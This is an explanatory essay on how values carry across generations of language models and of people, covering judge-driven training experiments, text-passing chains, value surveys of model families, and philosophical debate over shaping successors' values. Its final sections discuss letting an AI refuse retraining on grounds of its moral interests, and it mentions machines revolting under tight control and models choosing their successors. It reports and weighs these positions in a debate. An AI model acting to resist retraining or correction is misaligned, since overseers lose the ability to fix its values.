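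Traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough examples, bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. When the models wrote documents instead of answers, a trait grew by 15 or more points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to tiny changes in the number of training examples. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but almost vanished when it had trained on 26. One model scored nearly the maximum for optimism by writing mostly emojis.

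Traits grew reliably when the researchers used preference training and never restarted from the original model. The better answer in each pair came from the latest model and the worse one from the original, so every cycle pushed the model further in the direction it had already moved. Optimism and bliss rose cycle after cycle, in some runs to an extreme. Restarting from the original model each cycle mostly prevented this. Developers can keep training the same model for as long as they like, which has no parallel in human generations because every child starts afresh.

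### When a judge chooses what the next model learns

Developers often have a judge, which may be another model, select the best answers for training. *Value Dynamics*, a 2026 project, treats this as a kind of breeding. Breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

**R = h²S**

S is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of the whole generation. The heritability h² is the fraction of that difference that the offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change from one generation to the next. If a herd's cows average 20 liters of milk a day, a breeder selects cows that average 24, and h² is 0.5, the next generation should average 22.

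The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. Fine-tuning had made them tend either to choose risky gambles or to describe their own code as insecure. In each round, the model wrote six answers to each question, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The value was a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of answers in which the model chose the gamble.

The best simple rule set the model's next value to the average of the answers the judge kept, which is equivalent to h² = 1. Without selection, S is zero and the value doesn't change, which roughly matches what Roe and colleagues found in their chains without preference training.

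S can be predicted before the judge chooses:

**S ≈ spread × agreement**

Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. If the judge's scores follow a bell curve, the top two of six average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close enough to 1 that the formula needs no further factor.

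Suppose a model chooses the gamble half the time, so the spread is 0.5, and the judge's agreement with risk-taking is 0.2. The share of gambles should rise by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to 60 percent. If agreement stays the same, the share reaches 70, 79 and 87 percent over the next three rounds. The rise slows because the answers become more alike, so the judge has less variation to select from. In the two-trait model of human transmission, change slows for the same reason as one trait takes over.

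*Value Dynamics* used measurements from the first round to forecast where each run would end. The average error was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change, which was easy to beat because the judges were actively moving the values. The rule had a smaller advantage when forecasting one round at a time, with an error of 0.081 compared with 0.128 for no change, even though it already used the judge's choices.

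Changing the judge could reverse the trend. In one run, the value had climbed almost to the top of the risk scale, but it fell after the researcher switched to a judge that always preferred the least risky answers. In another run, the answers had become so similar that the value stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model made them varied again, and the judge could then shift the value. Each of these results comes from a single experiment.

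Agreement is harder to forecast, because a judge's preferences depend on the answers it compares, and training keeps changing those answers. Some runs that differed only in their random seed moved in opposite directions.

A model that helps build its successor could also act as a judge. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) found that models' choices about a successor in hypothetical multiple-choice scenarios depended on what they had been trained to regard as themselves.

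### Chains that pass on text

In other experiments, models pass on a text while their weights stay fixed. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues gave a model a text written by a person, passed its version to a new copy of the model, and continued for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks: rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it or continuing it. At each step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was.

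To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = I + s × initial score

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads toward I/(1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − s. Suppose texts that start with a difficulty of 10 end at 13, and texts that start at 20 end at 15. Then s is 0.2 and I is 11, so the attractor's position is 13.75 and its strength is 0.8.

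Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell to near zero. Testing only one step could be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, a Mistral model wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. Fitting a line can also mislead because it gives only one attractor, and with two Llama models the positivity scores gathered around two separate values.

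These models are now old, but newer ones also distort text in chains. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured how paraphrasing changes the certainty of medical statements. For one Claude 4.5 model, the distortion grew from 20 percent after one round to 40 percent after five. But in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), some repeatedly rephrased sentences soon began cycling through a few versions, while others kept changing.

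Such chains reveal leanings that the models already have, rather than one model giving another its values. Conversation between models seems to change values little, at least in simulations. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), only 2 to 7 percent of the simulated people drifted from their initial values over repeated discussions.

### Do the chains end at the learner's leanings?

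Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of learners who sample from their Bayesian posteriors ends up at their shared prior, whatever the first teacher believed. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) assumed that language models behave this way and used 100 chains to infer GPT-4's priors about the world.

In one task, a model was given the number of heads in 10 coin flips and predicted the number in 100 flips. A computer then simulated 10 new flips with the predicted share of heads, and the model predicted again. As these steps were repeated, the predictions ended at all heads or all tails, consistent with an assumption that a coin always lands on the same side.

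*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation. A model might repeat the share of heads it has just seen, predicting 70 in 100 after seeing 7 in 10. The share would then drift at random, as in a population of ten, until it was all heads or all tails. Seventy percent of the chains that start at 7 heads would end at all heads, even though the model has no bias toward either side.

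Starting chains from different points helps distinguish drift from convergence to a prior. GPT-4o-mini's final results depended on where the chain began, as expected under drift. Two Claude models always ended near half heads, and a Llama model always ended at a low share of heads, as expected if chains converge to a prior. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero. When the task was to guess how long a person of a given age would live, every model's chains converged to the same results from any start. Convergence to a prior therefore occurs for some models and tasks, and a chain's end point is evidence of a prior only if different starts lead to it.

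*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives similar but weaker support, from an experiment that retrained the models at each step. Over ten generations, a fresh copy of the original model was trained on 50,000 passages written by its predecessor. One set of chains started with ordinary text and another with artificially regular text. The researchers scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. The two sets scored 0.47 and 0.54 by the third generation, and 0.31 and 0.33 by the tenth.

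A shared prior would produce this, but so would a general loss of structure from any starting point. Keeping only the passages that scored best on comprehension tests maintained the grammatical consistency, while keeping a random selection did not. As in *Value Dynamics*, selection can lead a chain to a different outcome than the learners' own leanings would.

### Values across GPT, Qwen and Llama

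Successive commercial models offer a less controlled comparison. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put survey questions to 106 models, with 150,000 queries each. They placed the models and about 95,000 human respondents on the same ten scales of basic values, such as security, tradition and stimulation (a taste for novelty and excitement). They conclude that values have become more concentrated with each generation of GPT, Qwen and Llama models, most clearly from GPT-2 to GPT-5.

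Their own figures do not support this for recent GPT models:

| Model | Variation in its answers | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.079 | 0.764 |

GPT-5's answers vary more than those of any earlier GPT model in the table, while the two Qwen models' answers vary by nearly the same amount. For Llama, the comparable figures cover only two models of different sizes. The claim is based on plots of the answers, which cannot show all ten values at once.

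Starting from GPT-2 also exaggerates the trend. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to follow instructions, so its scattered answers may reflect a failure to handle the questions more than a variety of values. Zhang and colleagues found separately that training a model to follow instructions makes its answers more concentrated. That change in training could account for much of the difference between GPT-2 and its successors.

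Some values recur. Stimulation, for example, ranks first for all four GPT models in the table. But OpenAI may have trained each model on similar text and toward similar goals, which would make them alike even if none had learned from its predecessor. To run an equivalent of the adoption studies, someone would have to retrain GPT-5 without whatever GPT-4o contributed, which nobody outside OpenAI can do.

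## How far one generation should fix the next one's values

Models of cultural transmission describe how parents, states and developers shape their successors' values, but not how far they should. Bisin and Verdier prove that parents put too much effort into passing on their values, but their proof doesn't account for what the children think of that effort. Philosophers and economists have debated how far one generation should go, some writing about children and others about AI systems or the distant future.

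### Power over people who come later

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including earlier generations over later ones. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would live under its power, and a few hundred of its members would probably hold that power.

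Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis saw two safeguards in older education. Its methods worked badly, and teachers considered themselves bound by the morality they taught. He called this inherited morality the Tao and thought cultures everywhere had recognized it. A Roman father who taught his son that it was noble to die for one's country was sharing a belief he held himself. Lewis thought a father who taught this without believing it, because it was useful for sons to believe, would be treating his son as a poultry-keeper treats chickens.

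Lewis also argued that people who could manufacture morality would have no way to decide which morality to manufacture. If they regarded their sense of duty as a product they could alter, they couldn't use it to decide whether to keep it. They could act only on impulses that don't depend on a belief about what is right, such as the desire for pleasure.

Some parents in the economic models resemble Lewis's second father. In Adriani and Sonderegger's model, parents teach honesty only because it is advantageous. Developers who train an AI model to defer to humans also teach a norm that they don't follow themselves. Lewis might accept this if the same rule applied to both developers and the model, for instance that anyone whose judgment nobody can yet check should accept supervision.

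In *On the abolition of man* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that Lewis never says what people should do if there is no objective morality. In such a world, Lewis's argument would make every parent a tyrant, because a mother who teaches kindness would also be acting on her own preference. That conclusion would be unwelcome, but it doesn't show that an objective morality exists.

Carlsmith also thinks Lewis confuses creating a person with altering one. Suppose a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. This changes who gets created, but it doesn't alter an existing person. Carlsmith also considers Bob free, because he acts on his own reasons even if his creator could predict what he would do. For example, a woman who discovered that a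 powerful being had created her to have the goals she has could still quit her job.

People who can change their values still have values while they decide. They can refuse to make themselves love cruelty because they care about the suffering that would follow. This answers Lewis's claim that they would have only impulse to go on, but not his fear of what powerful people would choose. Carlsmith accepts that a dictator could still tyrannize the future by filling it with happy, loyal copies of himself. Each copy might be as glad to exist as Bob, so a successor's gratitude is not enough to justify its creator's choice.

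### The right to an open future

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, describes this as a set of rights "in trust", which children can't exercise until they grow up. Parents can violate these rights long before then. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) gives the example of cutting off a baby's legs, which violates the right to walk later. Feinberg reasoned that if adults are entitled to choose how they live, parents and courts should protect that choice until the child is old enough to make it.

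The usual reply is that every upbringing closes some options. A girl who practices the violin four hours a day will probably never be a champion gymnast, and a child raised without religion can't have a devout childhood later. Giving children a free choice also doesn't necessarily make the result less predictable. In the earlier example of religious sheltering, children who were free to choose became secular as reliably as sheltered children kept their parents' faith. The two upbringings differ more in whether the child gains enough independence and knowledge of other ways of life to change course. Feinberg's right is therefore easier to defend as protection for the ability to reconsider than as a duty to maximize options.

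Millum, in *No right to an open future*, argues that there is no distinctive right to an open future, and that the justified claims made in its name follow from the child's interests or from other uncontroversial rights. For example, one can object to maiming a baby without a theory of open futures. But applying Millum's alternative still requires deciding whether a child has an interest in being able to leave the parents' religion, which is what the families in question dispute.

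Feinberg thought parents should keep open the options that suit a child's natural tendencies. Carlsmith's essay raises a difficulty for this view, because a young child's character is partly unformed. Parents who teach generosity may wonder whether their child would reject it on reflection, but there may not yet be any fact about the child that settles this. An untrained neural network has no natural tendencies, so developers can't apply Feinberg's advice to it.

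*Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* reports that philosophers also disagree about how genetic selection might threaten this right. Choosing one embryo over another resembles diverting the boulder, because the child who is born never had the other embryo's future to lose.

### Preserving today's mistakes

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) concerns the values of whole civilizations. He compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not after it sets. He argues that today's values probably contain serious errors, as those of slaveholding societies did. He also thinks advanced AI could let whoever controls it preserve a set of values indefinitely, because AI systems can copy themselves and need not die. Any errors in those values would then last as long as civilization does.

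Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* explains how technology could make such preservation accurate. A future government could store AI minds and ask them to judge new situations by the founders' values, and digital error correction would make copying mistakes extremely unlikely. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, keeping three copies and going with the majority reduces the chance of error to about three in a million. Human transmission is far less reliable. A value with even a 1 percent chance of changing in each generation has only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred generations unchanged.

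MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates the good life, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible. He recommends free speech, political experiments, and norms that prevent any country from becoming too populous. He admits this is paradoxical, since some institutions would have to become permanent to keep values from becoming permanent.

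Robin Hanson, in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), doubts that immortality would make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change their values, and software deteriorates even though it needs no body. Accurate storage solves only part of this problem, because an AI mind could preserve its founders' instructions exactly and still interpret them in a way they would have rejected.

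Hanson's more serious objection to the remedy is that a body powerful enough to hold back competition for centuries could also impose its own values permanently. MacAskill could reply that unrestricted competition risks the same outcome, because it might end with one military power dominating everyone else. Which course is riskier depends on whether anyone can design a central authority that gives up power when it should, and neither argument establishes that.

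*What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, another review, considers openness the most prudent way to respect future generations' autonomy, though it points out that openness is itself a value they may regret inheriting. A generation that inherits openness can at least debate whether to give it up, a chance it may never get with a rigid creed.

### Hanson's fear of cultural drift

MacAskill worries that values will stop changing, but Hanson worries that they change too freely. His argument, which *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes at length, is that norms are harder than technology to test alone. A firm can try a new machine by itself, but a family can't easily try a new system of marriage or status. Improving shared norms therefore requires many cultures, some of which fail while others spread.

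Hanson argues that modern life has removed these conditions. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single elite culture. Peace and wealth keep unsuccessful cultures from dying out. Activists, whom modern people treat as heroes, keep changing norms for reasons that have little to do with whether a culture can sustain itself. He calls the result cultural drift, even though much of the change is deliberate.

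Even if most changes in norms are harmful, they can lead to improvement when there is enough variety and selection among cultures. Suppose four of every five changes make a culture one point worse at sustaining itself, and the fifth makes it one point better. A single world culture would lose 0.6 points per change on average. If 1,000 separate cultures each make one change, about 200 improve, and if these replace the rest, the average ends up one point above where it started.

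Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. He expects the population to shrink and innovation to stop, and he estimates that the progress still to come before then equals a little over half a century's worth at past rates. He predicts that the descendants of insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually repopulate the world.

The forecast about innovation is the weakest part of Hanson's argument. Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, said his results were not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson think universities and other specialized institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. But the history of innovation is too uneven for population alone to predict it well. Hanson also accepts that sufficiently cheap human-level AI would solve the population problem.

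*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises another objection by asking from whose perspective drift is a problem. Norms are "adaptive" if they help a culture survive and spread, and slavery has helped some cultures do that. Hanson himself wants to protect truth-seeking, but he expects a future shaped by harsher selection to discard it. His argument therefore works only if the values people care about are more likely to survive if selection is restored than if drift continues.

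### Whether digital minds would drift too

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson applies the theory to human-level AI systems and computer emulations of human brains. He expects selection to be much stronger among them. If people can make new digital minds faster than the economy grows, competition will push wages down to subsistence, and minds or groups with unhelpful norms will fail. The effect on cultural variety is less clear, because easy communication would make digital cultures more alike, but groups might handle the transition from humans to AI differently.

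Hanson sees no reason for the cultures of digital minds to naturally drift at a very different rate from human cultures if those minds inherit humanity's mixture of caution and admiration for activists. But humans who fear AI might control digital minds so tightly that they can't form cultures of their own. Humans and machines would then share one drifting culture until the machines revolted. Hanson considers this a neglected downside of AI safety.

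Today's AI industry partly fits his concern about variety, since a few developers supply most of the models in use. But developers discard versions they dislike, and this form of selection doesn't require poverty or war. Forethought's point about accurate copying is also a reason not to assume that digital minds would drift as humans do. Selection at subsistence wages would favor minds that are cheap and useful, which may have little to do with what humans or the minds themselves value.

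### Fear of AI as fear of descendants

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* (2023), Hanson argues that much fear of AI is really fear of the future. He starts from the premises that human values are very flexible, that cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that all three will probably change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. He concludes that even purely human descendants would soon have values alien to ours, and asks why people should fear this more when the descendants are machines.

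One answer is that human nature limits how much values can change. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts Katja Grace suggesting to Hanson that people share core values, such as happiness, beneath the ones that change. Hanson replied that ancient people didn't care much about happiness. The disagreement matters because shared biology would constrain the values of human descendants but not those of AI systems.

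Hanson's Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) adds that AI systems will inherit human culture, including love, law and music, and pass it on to the systems they help build. He argues that natural selection favors creatures that side with their descendants, however strange those descendants are. But what natural selection favors doesn't settle what people should do. Lewis had already rejected attempts to base morality on instinct for the same reason.

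In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that AI systems will fit into the human economy to the conclusion that their values will resemble ours. Laws may also stop protecting humans once AI systems hold most of the power. Fearing that successors will kill people is different from disliking their music or marriage customs.

Hanson also points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values. Carlsmith replies that almost any successor would be glad its predecessors hadn't fixed its values, including one that loved causing suffering. He proposes asking whether the Greeks would approve of our values after careful reflection. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning caused most changes in values.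 If he is right, the Greeks might still be horrified by the modern world after reflecting, and leaving our successors' values open as they did would mean accepting a future that we find just as horrifying.

Carlsmith still thinks Hanson has found a real problem. *An even deeper atheism* (2024) considers the claim that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would destroy nearly everything worthwhile. People differ in their values too, so the same reasoning could imply that we shouldn't trust any other human, or even our own future selves. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either explain why differences among humans are less dangerous or avoid giving anyone that much power.

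### When shaping an AI would be tyranny

Carlsmith's distinction between creating a new person, Bob, and altering an existing one, Alice, doesn't fully excuse AI developers. Training changes a network repeatedly, and at some point the network might have values that it would not want anyone to change. If such a system's interests matter morally, further training could resemble brainwashing.

Carlsmith gives no complete rule, but he suggests that influence is easier to justify when the other party understands it, agrees to it and is free to leave. He also thinks the method matters. He welcomes thought experiments meant to change his moral views, but would object to someone directly adjusting his neurons for the same purpose. By this standard, even training Claude on ethical reasons differs from persuading a person, because training changes the weights whether or not the model finds the reasons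 convincing.

The reason for changing someone's values can sometimes justify the method. Carlsmith thinks it is permissible to shoot a Nazi with a dart that permanently makes him kind if that is the only way to stop him from killing five children. He thinks shooting a peaceful neighbor who loves paperclips with the same dart would be different. Similarly, he finds it easier to justify changing an AI system to prevent violence than to make it an ideal servant once everyone is safe.

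If a generation refused to shape its successors' values, chance, natural selection and other people would determine them instead. The opposite danger is that successors that serve their makers perfectly may also inherit their makers' limits. The computer scientist Conitzer illustrates this with a thought experiment about humans who are aligned with the interests of ants and never develop science.

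### Three separate disagreements

The dispute is partly about whether values tend to improve over generations. Suppose a society has a 70 percent chance of being right about some moral question. If each generation has a 20 percent chance of correcting a mistaken view and a 5 percent chance of abandoning a correct one, the chance of being right rises toward 80 percent. If the two rates are reversed, it falls toward 20 percent, and if they are equal, it falls toward 50 percent. Leaving the question to later generations therefore improves the long-run odds only if each generation is more than 2.3 times as likely to correct a mistaken view as to abandon a correct one. MacAskill hopes that reflection can achieve this, while Hanson doubts that reflection has had much influence. Polls give some support to the idea that arguments affect values, but people can also be persuaded by arguments that are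 wrong.

Giving successors better values would not settle whether they can consent or object to them. Children can't consent to their upbringing, but they can reject it later, and Feinberg's "right to an open future" protects their ability to do so. People who don't yet exist can't be asked. A language model can be asked whether it accepts its values, but training shapes its answer, so its approval is weak evidence of consent if developers trained it to approve.

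It also matters who, if anyone, can reverse the influence. MacAskill's argument favors keeping mistakes correctable, which for AI means that developers should be able to retrain a model. Carlsmith's concern about brainwashing favors letting a model refuse retraining, if its interests matter morally. These aims rarely conflict in human families, because grown children can revise their own values. But they can conflict for AI, because a developer able to correct a model's values could also make them worse, and letting the model refuse harmful changes would also let it refuse needed corrections.
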